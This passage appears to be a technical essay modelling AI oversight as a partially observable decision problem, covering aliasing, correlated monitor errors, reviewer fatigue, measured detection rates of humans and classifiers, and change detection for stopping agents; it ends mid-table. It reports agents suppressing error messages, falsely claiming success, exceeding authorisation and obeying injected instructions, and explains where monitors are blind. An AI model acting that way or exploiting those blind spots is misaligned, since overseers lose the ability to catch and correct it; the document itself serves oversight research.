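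The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal indicates that a single output is harmful. It is the probability of the signal if the output is harmful, divided by its probability if the output is harmless. For a flag, this is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Each independent flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 18, and each independent look without a flag multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.1. A few independent looks are usually enough to tell whether the output is harmful.

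### Aliasing does not average out

If two outputs produce the same signal, or the same distribution of signals, every likelihood ratio between them is 1, so no number of observations changes the odds. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has to install software and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator cannot determine by rereading it whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and suppressed the error messages.

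Nothing in this example is random. Lang and colleagues note that observations can be ambiguous even when the state fully determines the observation. A reviewer who always gives the same verdict on the same output may therefore be worse than an erratic one, and measuring consistency won't reveal the ambiguity.

Aliasing can also make different mixtures of outputs look the same. Suppose, in the table above, that the overseer sees only whether the monitor raised a flag, which it does for 4% of correct changes, 15% of subtly wrong ones and 90% of harmful ones. Because these rates differ, repeated independent checks of one change would eventually reveal which kind it is. But checking each of many changes once doesn't reveal how common each kind is. The monitor would flag about 15% of a batch whether all the changes were subtly wrong or 13% were harmful and the rest correct. With the full set of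 verdicts, the overseer could tell these batches apart, because "looks faulty" would come up 15% of the time in the first and about 6% in the second.

Work on learning in POMDPs gives exact conditions for identifying a single state from repeated signals and for recovering how often each state occurs in a mixture. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) calls a POMDP "distinguishable" if any two states produce different distributions of signals. One signal may not identify the state, but several signals from the same state can. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that the observation matrix has full rank, which means state frequencies can be recovered from signal frequencies, exactly when no two mixtures with no states in common produce the same distribution of signals.

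An average detection rate can hide aliasing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model checking the work of agents that handle customer transactions detects roughly 20% of defect patterns. An overseer could correct for a judge that caught every defect at random one time in five. But if the judge always catches one pattern and never the other four, those four are aliased with good work and could become ten times as common without producing more flags. The paper concludes that the true rate of defects cannot be inferred from a flag rate near zero. Estimating it requires checking a sample by other means.

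### Seeing everything without understanding it

The perceived output is what the overseer believes the agent did, rather than what appears on the screen. For example, a reviewer may read the one line where two program changes differ, yet judge both changes harmless for lack of the expertise to recognize the flaw. The changes are then aliased for this reviewer, meaning they produce the same perceived output, even though nothing was hidden.

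The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the task of avoiding this "informed oversight", which means the overseer should be able to work out any information the agent has about how good a proposed action is. One of Christiano's examples is an agent that defends a computer system. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing about whether an attack is under way. In another example, an agent asked for an original picture adapts an existing one. The agent needed only one picture to copy, but a reviewer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. Even a reviewer who is more capable than the agent can be at a disadvantage, because the agent has information about how it produced the output.

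If the reviewer rejects whatever they don't understand, they will reject some good outputs too, because both good and bad outputs can produce the added signal "unclear". Christiano objects that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent barred from them would be much less useful than its competitors. The alternative is to change the kernel by giving the reviewer information that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, such as access to how the agent reached its answer or an explanation of what a suspicious line does. An explanation helps only if it differs between good and bad outputs, and an agent that gains from approval has a reason to make both explanations sound the same.

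### When one signal is more informative than another

A reviewer's verdict can't contain more information about the output than the log from which the reviewer derived it. The statistician David Blackwell made comparisons of this kind precise around 1950. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which one signal is at most as informative as a second if someone who doesn't know the state could generate the first from the second by a random procedure that doesn't depend on the state. The first signal is then a garbling of the second.

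For instance, if someone deleted a third of the monitor's flags at random, the overseer would receive flags for 60% of harmful outputs and 3.3% of harmless ones. The result would be a garbled version of the original monitor. It would produce fewer false alarms, but each remaining flag would still raise the overseer's belief in harm to 15%, and the overseer would miss more harmful outputs.

Many pairs of monitors can't be ranked in this way. For example, a stricter monitor might flag 60% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Neither it nor the original monitor is a garbling of the other. A flag from the stricter monitor raises the belief in harm to about 38%, so an overseer who would stop the agent only if harm were at least 30% likely would act on that flag but ignore every flag from the original. Without a flag, the belief in harm is 0.4% with the stricter monitor and 0.1% with the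 original, so an overseer who releases code only if the chance of harm is below 0.2% could use the original but would get nothing from the stricter one.

By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" part has a short proof. A decision-maker with the first signal could always scramble it into the second and act on the result, so the best use of the first signal is at least as good as the best use of the second. Having no signal is the extreme case of garbling, so free information never lowers the expected reward of a lone decision-maker who uses it correctly.

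To see this in numbers, let each harmful output that gets through incur a loss of 10 and each harmless output that the overseer stops incur a loss of 1. Over 10,000 outputs:

- With no monitor, the overseer approves everything, and the 100 harmful outputs lead to a loss of 1,000.
- With the garbled monitor, the overseer stops all flagged outputs. Forty harmful ones get through and 330 harmless ones are stopped, for a loss of 730.
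- With the original monitor, ten harmful outputs get through and 495 harmless ones are stopped, for a loss of 595.

The theorem requires the decision-maker to know the kernel. Suppose the monitor really flags 15% of harmless outputs but the overseer still believes it flags 5%. Stopping every flagged output leads to a loss of 100 + 1,485 = 1,585, far more than with no monitor. An overseer who knew the true rate would calculate that a flag means only a 6% chance of harm, ignore the flags and lose 1,000. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) study decision-makers who know only part of how their signals arise. For such decision-makers, the value of information also depends on their attitude to ambiguity, meaning to probabilities they can't determine.

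When an AI agent affects what the overseer sees, the overseer must know how the agent behaves to know the kernel. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the AI's policy and the rest of the model can form calibrated beliefs, even if the AI makes the signals less informative. The human becomes less certain but isn't systematically misled. Overseers of current agents rarely know close to that much.

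The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can ignore information without difficulty. People often can't, as the verbose display in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests. A log contains at least as much information as its summary, but a hurried reader may get less information from the log than from the summary.

### Several monitors

How much a second noisy monitor helps depends on whether it makes its mistakes on the same outputs as the first. In the running example, the odds of harm start at 1 to 99. If the monitors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds by 18, so two flags raise them to 324 to 99, a belief of about 77%. If the monitors always err together, the second flag is certain once the first has come, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at the 15% reached after the first flag.

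Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the cases in between. If two monitors each make an error with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both make it with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The formula applies to false alarms with p = 0.05 and to missed harm with p = 0.10. If the correlation is the same for both:

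| Correlation of errors | Belief in harm after two flags | Harmful outputs that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 15% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.3 is enough to remove most of the second flag's benefit, and Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation close to that. They tested 15 openly available models in pairs on five sets of true and false statements, and counted how often both models accepted the same false statement. They tested the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input. Probes reduced these shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false statements, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

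A common recommendation is to choose monitors from different developers. In the same experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly. The formula shows that a less similar partner can cancel the benefit of lower correlation by making more errors of its own. These models judged fixed statements, and the researchers suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

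Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the number of effective votes above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer,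 and the annotators disagreed widely on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, and the number of effective votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Better models may still miss the same harmful outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Suppose two monitors' miss rates each fall from 10% to 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of harmful outputs that both miss then falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

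An overseer without the correct answers can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. Both statements cannot be true, so two models that accept both share an error. The method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Without the correct answers, the overseer cannot distinguish these cases from ones in which both models are right. Models trained to be consistent make most of their errors this way, so the check is least effective for the monitors that appear most reliable.

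### An overseer whose condition changes

So far the kernel has been fixed, but a human reviewer's error rates may change as the reviewer tires or comes to trust the agent. A POMDP can represent this by adding the reviewer's condition to the hidden state. The state becomes a pair (y, c), where y is the true output and c is, say, "alert" or "tired", and the kernel becomes O(o | y, c). Transition probabilities describe how the condition changes. Each review makes tiredness a little more likely, and a break makes it less likely. The same method can represent trust, which grows with each review that finds no problem and drops after a visible failure.

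Suppose, as before, that an alert reviewer flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, while a tired reviewer flags 40% and 2%. An unflagged output then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful if the reviewer was alert and a 0.6% chance if the reviewer was tired. A manager who doesn't know the reviewer's condition has to average over both possibilities.

The flags are evidence about the reviewer's condition. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer is tired, and the reviewer then passes 50 changes in a row. If the condition stays the same throughout, the chance of tiredness rises to about 60%, because a tired reviewer is more likely to produce such a run. But the run would also be more likely if the agent had improved, and the manager may not be able to distinguish the two explanations from the flags alone. The manager can distinguish them by inserting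 a change already known to be harmful. A tired reviewer is six times as likely to miss it as an alert one, so one miss is about as much evidence of tiredness as the 50 passes were.

A hidden condition also makes repeated reviews less useful than they seem. A reviewer who misses a flaw because they are tired will probably miss it again a minute later. The results of the two reviews are independent only given the reviewer's condition, so for anyone who doesn't know that condition, they are correlated, like the results of two correlated monitors.

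Few models of human feedback include changes in the evaluator's internal state, such as fatigue or trust. Lang and colleagues assume no such changes, but they mention one exception, a 2024 paper by Kausik and colleagues in which the evaluator's choices depend on an unobserved state that changes over time, much like a mood. Adding such a state requires estimating transition probabilities for fatigue or trust. The agent can then also affect the observation probabilities without altering any log, since the number and timing of the changes it submits help determine how tired the evaluator is.

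## How often overseers misperceive: measured error rates

The error rates so far have been illustrative, but several studies from 2026 measured real ones for people and automated monitors. Some are far worse than the running example's 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, and they vary so much between settings that no single kernel fits them all.

### People who review an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automated check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement or mishandled a rare case but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered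 only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. They were about equally confident whether or not they caught it. On a five-point scale, their confidence in the first round of tasks averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, and in the second round it averaged 4.22 and 3.94. A manager could therefore learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although fixing the defect may account for part of the difference.

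Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants chose checks that could not distinguish the defective code from correct code, a form of aliasing that they could have removed with a different check.

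Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their redesigned display made people more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A larger experiment found a much lower detection rate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one permission prompt whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so people may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

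Data from real use are consistent with low vigilance but do not establish a detection rate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If nearly all prompts are for harmless commands, the users' false-alarm rate cannot be much above 3%. Combining this with the testers' 13.6% detection rate gives a rough kernel for human approval. A rejection multiplies the odds of harm by 0.136 ÷ 0.03, or about 4.5, and an approval multiplies them by 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.9. An approval would then lower a 1% belief in harm only to 0.9%. These figures are only indicative because they combine data from paid testers and ordinary users. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the prompts.

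The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so a kernel measured at one checkpoint does not describe everything an overseer does. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers restrict the agent in advance, plan the work with it, watch it, and review the result. In a survey cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed systems run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes.

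### Automated monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about only the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action.

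On 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work, the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6%, but with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared version history.

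If these rates are accurate, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 (0.83 ÷ 0.004), compared with 18 in the running example. Other monitors are much weaker. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well monitors detect agents that falsely claim success. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a classifier trained on word frequencies found 72% of the false claims, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Flagging runs at random would have found 10%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so current models may do better.

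A monitor can also read the agent's internal states. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tests such a monitor on pairs of simulated office tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one fact, which determines whether the agent is authorised to take a critical action. For example, an agent told to cut a cloud-computing bill might read that another team has reserved a cluster of servers. In the matching version, the agent is allowed to shut the cluster down. The monitor computes a weighted sum of the agent's internal activity after the agent has reasoned about an action but before it writes the command. Across four openly available models, the monitor flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of the same kinds of action when they were authorised. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by between 6 and 14.

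Monitors that read only text did about as well at that point. The researchers compared them by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted action, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The internal monitor scored 0.94, a trained text classifier 0.93 and a language model reading the chain of thought 0.94. By then the agent has usually written down its plan, so the text contains much the same information. Immediately after the agent read the decisive fact, before it had written about it, the internal monitor scored slightly higher than the others, but its score of 0.58 was not much better than chance.

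The internal monitor's clearest advantage at the moment of action is that it doesn't require running a second language model. It may also help predict false reports. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a version of it predicted 60% of the cases where an agent later misreported a violation, compared with 55% for the trained text classifier and 11% for the language model. There were only 65 false reports, too few to show whether the monitor is better than the classifier.

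### Why no monitor can flag a violation before the decisive fact is visible

Fayyazi and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor of this kind. They consider a pair of matched tasks, where the action is authorised in one but not the other and the agent has not yet seen the fact that distinguishes them. Both tasks begin with the same instructions and tools, so an agent run with the same random seed takes the same first action in each. It then receives the same reply, because nothing visible differs yet, and its context is still the same at the second step. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the two contexts remain identical until the distinguishing fact appears.

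A monitor's verdict depends on that context. Internal activity adds nothing, because the context and the model's weights fully determine it. Therefore, at any point before the fact appears,

Pr(flag | unauthorised) = Pr(flag | authorised).

The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the two cases are aliased, and a more capable monitor with the same inputs cannot separate them. In the experiments, AUROC was 0.48–0.51 for violations that came before the decisive fact, consistent with the proof, and 0.77–0.95 for violations that came after it.

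The proof compares tasks that differ in only one fact, but real authorised and unauthorised actions often differ in other ways too. If agents overstep more often on live systems than on test systems, for example, a monitor can do better than chance by noticing which kind of system the agent is acting on. The limit also no longer applies if the monitor has a source that the agent has not consulted, such as a register of who owns each server. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to look up the missing fact before the agent acts.

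### What it takes to estimate a kernel

UK AISI wrote in December 2026 that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. One reason is that counting errors requires knowing the true output. The studies above solve this by planting defects, substituting dangerous commands or building matched tasks. Collecting real failures is more realistic but leaves out those that nobody noticed. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the classifier's miss rate on all harmful actions may be higher than 17%.

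When harm is rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort a monitor's measured detection rate. Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful and that the person labelling them recognises every one, but also labels 1% of the harmless outputs as harmful. About half of the test cases labelled harmful are then harmless. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would appear to detect only 48%.

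There must also be enough harmful cases. If a monitor misses none of 50 harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. The upper end is the miss rate p at which a perfect score would have a probability of just 2.5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025.

A monitor that misses one harmful output in 20 would still get a perfect score on this test about 8% of the time. To bring the upper end of the range for the miss rate down to 1%, a monitor would have to catch about 370 harmful outputs without a miss. If testers draw outputs at random and 1% are harmful, they need to label about 37,000 to find that many.

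Harmless cases are more plentiful than harmful ones, so the harmless row of a kernel is usually estimated more precisely. For Anthropic's earlier classifier, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-alarm rate and about 8% to 30% for the miss rate, which was measured on 52 real cases. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, decided in advance that testing whether a monitor could detect fabricated results would require at least ten of them. The agents produced two in the 55 planned runs and nine in all 175, so Dubey made no claim about detection. Dubey instead used a program that recalculates totals from the tool results, which needs no estimated threshold.

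The number of cases can also overstate how much evidence there is. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, which gives an interval of about 28% to 52% under the usual formula. But that formula treats the cases as independent, and the study used only six different defects. Participants fixed one of them 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. Recruiting more people would make the estimated detection rates for these six more precise, but it wouldn't show how reviewers handle other defects.

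### Whose labels count, and which test cases

Even with perfect information about what an agent did, reviewers may disagree about whether it was harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 proposed agent actions by hand as safe, needing approval or to be blocked, with many deliberately difficult cases. Three reviewers then labelled the same actions, and their agreement was a kappa of 0.52. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that is possible:

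κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The three reviewers were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so the figure is only a proxy for disagreement among people. It may reflect the instructions as much as the actions being reviewed.

The example does show how labels affect a kernel. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. Suppose the pragmatic reviewer's 87 include all 45 of the cautious reviewer's, and a monitor flags exactly the 80 actions the cautious reviewer did not call safe. The monitor then has no false alarms under the cautious reviewer's labels, but it falsely flags 42 of 87 safe actions, or 48%, under the pragmatic reviewer's. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts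 as harmful before it can measure a false-alarm rate.

The choice of test cases can matter even more. The following results are all for Claude Code's auto mode, although not all for the same version:

| Harmful test cases | Number | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
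| Real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Actions in deliberately varied server-maintenance tasks | 142 | 81% | BestHub |

The last row comes from an outside stress test that BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. Its designers varied how specific the user's request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode flagged 27 of 142 harmful actions (19%) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%), so in these tasks a flag was no evidence of harm. Part of the reason is that auto mode lets some kinds of action through without a check, and 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, it still missed 70% of the harmful ones. A language model labelled the actions harmful or harmless, with some human verification, and a stricter view of what the user had authorised would raise the number of misses.

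The internal-state monitor had a similar problem when Fayyazi and colleagues tried it on a public benchmark in which web pages, emails and other tool results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless actions, it flagged only 7% of the attacker's actions in one model and 9% in the other. The monitor had learned to detect whether an agent believes an action is unauthorised, but these agents had taken the attacker's instructions for the user's. After the researchers refitted the monitor on 29 tasks from the benchmark, its AUROC was 0.92–0.98. An overseer who moves a monitor to a new kind of work therefore needs labelled cases from that work.

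### A constant kernel and independent errors do not fit the data

The simplest kernel has one fixed detection rate, but in the study of paid testers, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation for at least part of the drop.

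Turan's paper includes a fatigue curve, but it comes from modelling, not human trials. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, more danger gets through when the reviewer sees every action (57%) than when the reviewer sees 64% of them (42%). Turan says that this result follows from the assumed curve. The paid testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, which suggests that perfect reliability is too optimistic a starting point.

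Recent experience with the agent may matter as well as fatigue. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They call this suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of agent use in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. If so, the reviewer's detection rate falls as the agent improves, and a rate measured on an error-prone agent will be too high for a more reliable successor.

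Detection rates can rise too. In the same programming study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues from earlier research on automation that relying on agents over longer periods erodes the skills a reviewer needs.

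The assumption that overseers err independently also fails. In Anthropic's comparison, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so their errors can be compared directly. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the two sets of errors had been independent, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they caught 6. The correlation between the errors is only about 0.09, much lower than between the language models in the previous section. Even so, adding the testers' judgments to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

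Differences in difficulty are enough to produce such correlations, even between reviewers who never communicate. Suppose that half of all defects are like the one that participants fixed 8% of the time and half are like the one they fixed 75% of the time. Two reviewers would both miss 92% × 92% of the hard defects and 25% × 25% of the easy ones, an average of 45%. A single reviewer misses 58.5% of defects on average, and squaring that figure gives only 34%. A kernel with separate rows for hard and easy defects gives the correct 45%, whereas one with a single row for "defective" gives 34%.

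Automated monitors' error rates may also change when developers release new agents. During pre-release tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make AI systems monitorable. They reported in December 2026 that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be higher than the rate for the next.

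## The overseer's decision: trust, inspect or stop

How an overseer should respond to a flag depends on both the error rates and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that letting a harmful output through costs $100 and stopping a harmless one costs $10. Suppose also that the agent works the same way whatever the overseer does, so the overseer faces a POMDP with fixed probabilities.

### One output: approve or stop

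Let p be the overseer's belief that an output is harmful. Approving the output has an expected loss of 100p, and stopping it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). Stopping is better when

100p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10 ÷ 110 ≈ 9.1%.

The belief at which the overseer should stop an output depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If harm were ten times as bad, the overseer should stop an output once the belief reached 1%. In the running example, a flag raises the belief from 1% to 15%, so the overseer should stop flagged outputs. Without a flag, the belief falls to 0.1%, so the overseer should approve the output.

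The monitor's value is how much it lowers the expected loss. The ratio of losses is the same as in the earlier comparison with a garbled monitor, so that result only needs converting to dollars per task. Without the monitor, the overseer approves everything and loses $1.00, because stopping everything would lose $9.90. An overseer who stops flagged outputs loses $0.595, with $0.10 from missed harm and $0.495 from false alarms. The monitor is therefore worth $0.405 per task, which is the most the overseer should pay for it. A perfect monitor would be worth $1.00. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 25 cents per task, compared with 5 cents for halving the miss rate.

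The same monitor can be worth much more or nothing at all, depending on how often the agent does harm:

| Share of harmful outputs | Loss without the monitor | Loss with the monitor | Value of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.30 | $0.30 (ignore flags) | $0 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $0.595 | $0.405 |
| 3% | $3.00 | $0.785 | $2.215 |
| 9.1% | $9.09 | $1.36 | $7.73 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 (stop everything) | $0 |

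A signal has value only if it can change the decision. When fewer than about 0.55% of outputs are harmful, even a flagged output is less than 9.1% likely to be harmful, so the overseer should approve it. When more than about 49% are harmful, the overseer should stop even unflagged outputs. The monitor is most useful when 9.1% of outputs are harmful, the rate at which an overseer without it would be indifferent between approving and stopping. If the agent improves enough, the monitor can become useless for this decision even though it still detects 90% of harmful outputs.

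### Inspecting before deciding

An overseer can inspect a flagged output before deciding whether to stop. Suppose a $2 inspection always reveals whether the output is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is. Inspecting is better than approving when 100p > 2, and better than stopping when 10(1 − p) > 2. The overseer should approve when p is below 2%, inspect when it is between 2% and 80%, and stop when it is above 80%.

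A flagged output has a 15% chance of being harmful, which now calls for an inspection. The overseer inspects 5.85% of outputs, at a cost of about $0.12 per task, and loses another $0.10 per task on harmful outputs that the monitor misses. The total is $0.217, compared with $0.595 for stopping every flagged output and $2.00 for inspecting everything. The monitor also stays useful for better agents, because a flag now changes the decision as long as at least 0.11% of outputs are harmful.

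All this assumes a reliable inspector. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects. Suppose an inspector finds 39% of harmful outputs, never raises a false alarm, and makes errors unrelated to the monitor's. If this inspector finds nothing wrong with a flagged output, the overseer's probability that it is harmful falls from 15.4% to 10.0%, which is still above the 9.1% threshold. The overseer should stop the output whatever the inspector reports, so the inspection has no value.

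### An agent that turns bad at an unknown time

So far the overseer has decided on each output separately, but some causes of harm persist across tasks. A faulty update or a hostile instruction in an agent's memory can affect every task that follows. The overseer then has to use evidence from many tasks to decide when to stop the agent itself.

Statisticians call this quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes its three elements: an observed process, a time at which its statistics change, and a decision-maker who tries to detect the change. The earliest method, Walter Shewhart's control chart for factories, raises an alarm when the latest measurement is too unusual. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can be slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) method instead adds up evidence over time.

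In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the change-detection problem that assigns probabilities to the time of the change. In POMDP terms, the agent's hidden state is "good" or "bad". A good agent turns bad with a fixed probability ρ before each task and then stays bad. The overseer can stop the agent or let it continue. According to *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), the best policy is to stop the agent as soon as the belief that it has turned bad crosses a threshold.

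One way to set the threshold is to choose α, the largest acceptable probability of stopping an agent that is still good. If the overseer stops only when its belief that the agent has turned bad exceeds 1 − α, the probability that any given stop is a mistake is at most α. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) notes that, as α becomes small, this rule's average delay comes close to the shortest achievable by any rule with the same limit on mistaken stops.

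Suppose a good agent produces 1% harmful outputs, a bad one produces 20%, and ρ is 0.1%. The monitor flags 5.85% of a good agent's outputs and 22% of a bad one's. Each flag multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by 0.22 ÷ 0.0585, or about 3.8, and each output without a flag multiplies them by 0.78 ÷ 0.9415, or about 0.83. Before each update, the overseer also accounts for the chance ρ that a good agent has just turned bad. This keeps the estimated probability that the agent is bad from falling below about 0.5%, even after a long run without flags.

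From there, six flags in a row would raise the belief to 2%, 8%, 25%, 56%, 82% and 95%. An overseer with α = 10% would stop the agent at the sixth. But a bad agent triggers a flag on only about one task in five, and the unflagged tasks in between lower the belief. Reaching 90% takes roughly 50 tasks on average, about ten of which have harmful outputs. If the overseer also stops each flagged output while this evidence builds up, only about one of those ten gets through.

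An overseer can start from losses instead of α. Let f be the loss from stopping a good agent and d the loss from each further task done by a bad one. Waiting one more task has an expected loss of at least d × p, so the overseer should stop no later than when p reaches f ÷ (f + d). With f = $500 and d = $19 (0.19 extra harmful outputs at $100 each), this threshold is 96%. The best threshold may be lower, because an agent that is bad now will keep causing losses after the next task.

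### What determines the delay

The speed of detection depends on how different good and bad behaviour look to the overseer. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one signal from a bad agent raises the logarithm of the odds that it is bad:

D = Σ P(o | bad) × ln [ P(o | bad) ÷ P(o | good) ], where the sum runs over all signals o.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review a result that holds even when nobody can assign probabilities to the time of the change. Here α is the rate of false stops, for example one per 1,000 tasks. As α becomes small, no rule can keep the average delay, in the worst case over change times, below approximately

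|ln α| ÷ D.

CUSUM reaches this limit. It keeps a running total, adds the logarithm of each signal's likelihood ratio, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The total tends to fall while the agent is good and rise once the agent is bad. Shiryaev's rule has a similar formula, but α is the probability of a false stop and the denominator is slightly larger. *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection* (2015) shows that the term added to the denominator is |ln(1 − ρ)|, because the passage of time is itself evidence that the agent may have turned bad.

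The formula is accurate only when false stops are very rare, so it is safer for comparisons than for predicting a particular delay. It implies that making false stops ten times rarer adds about ln 10 ÷ D tasks to the delay, where ln 10 ≈ 2.3:

| Harmful outputs after the change | What the overseer sees | D | Added delay |
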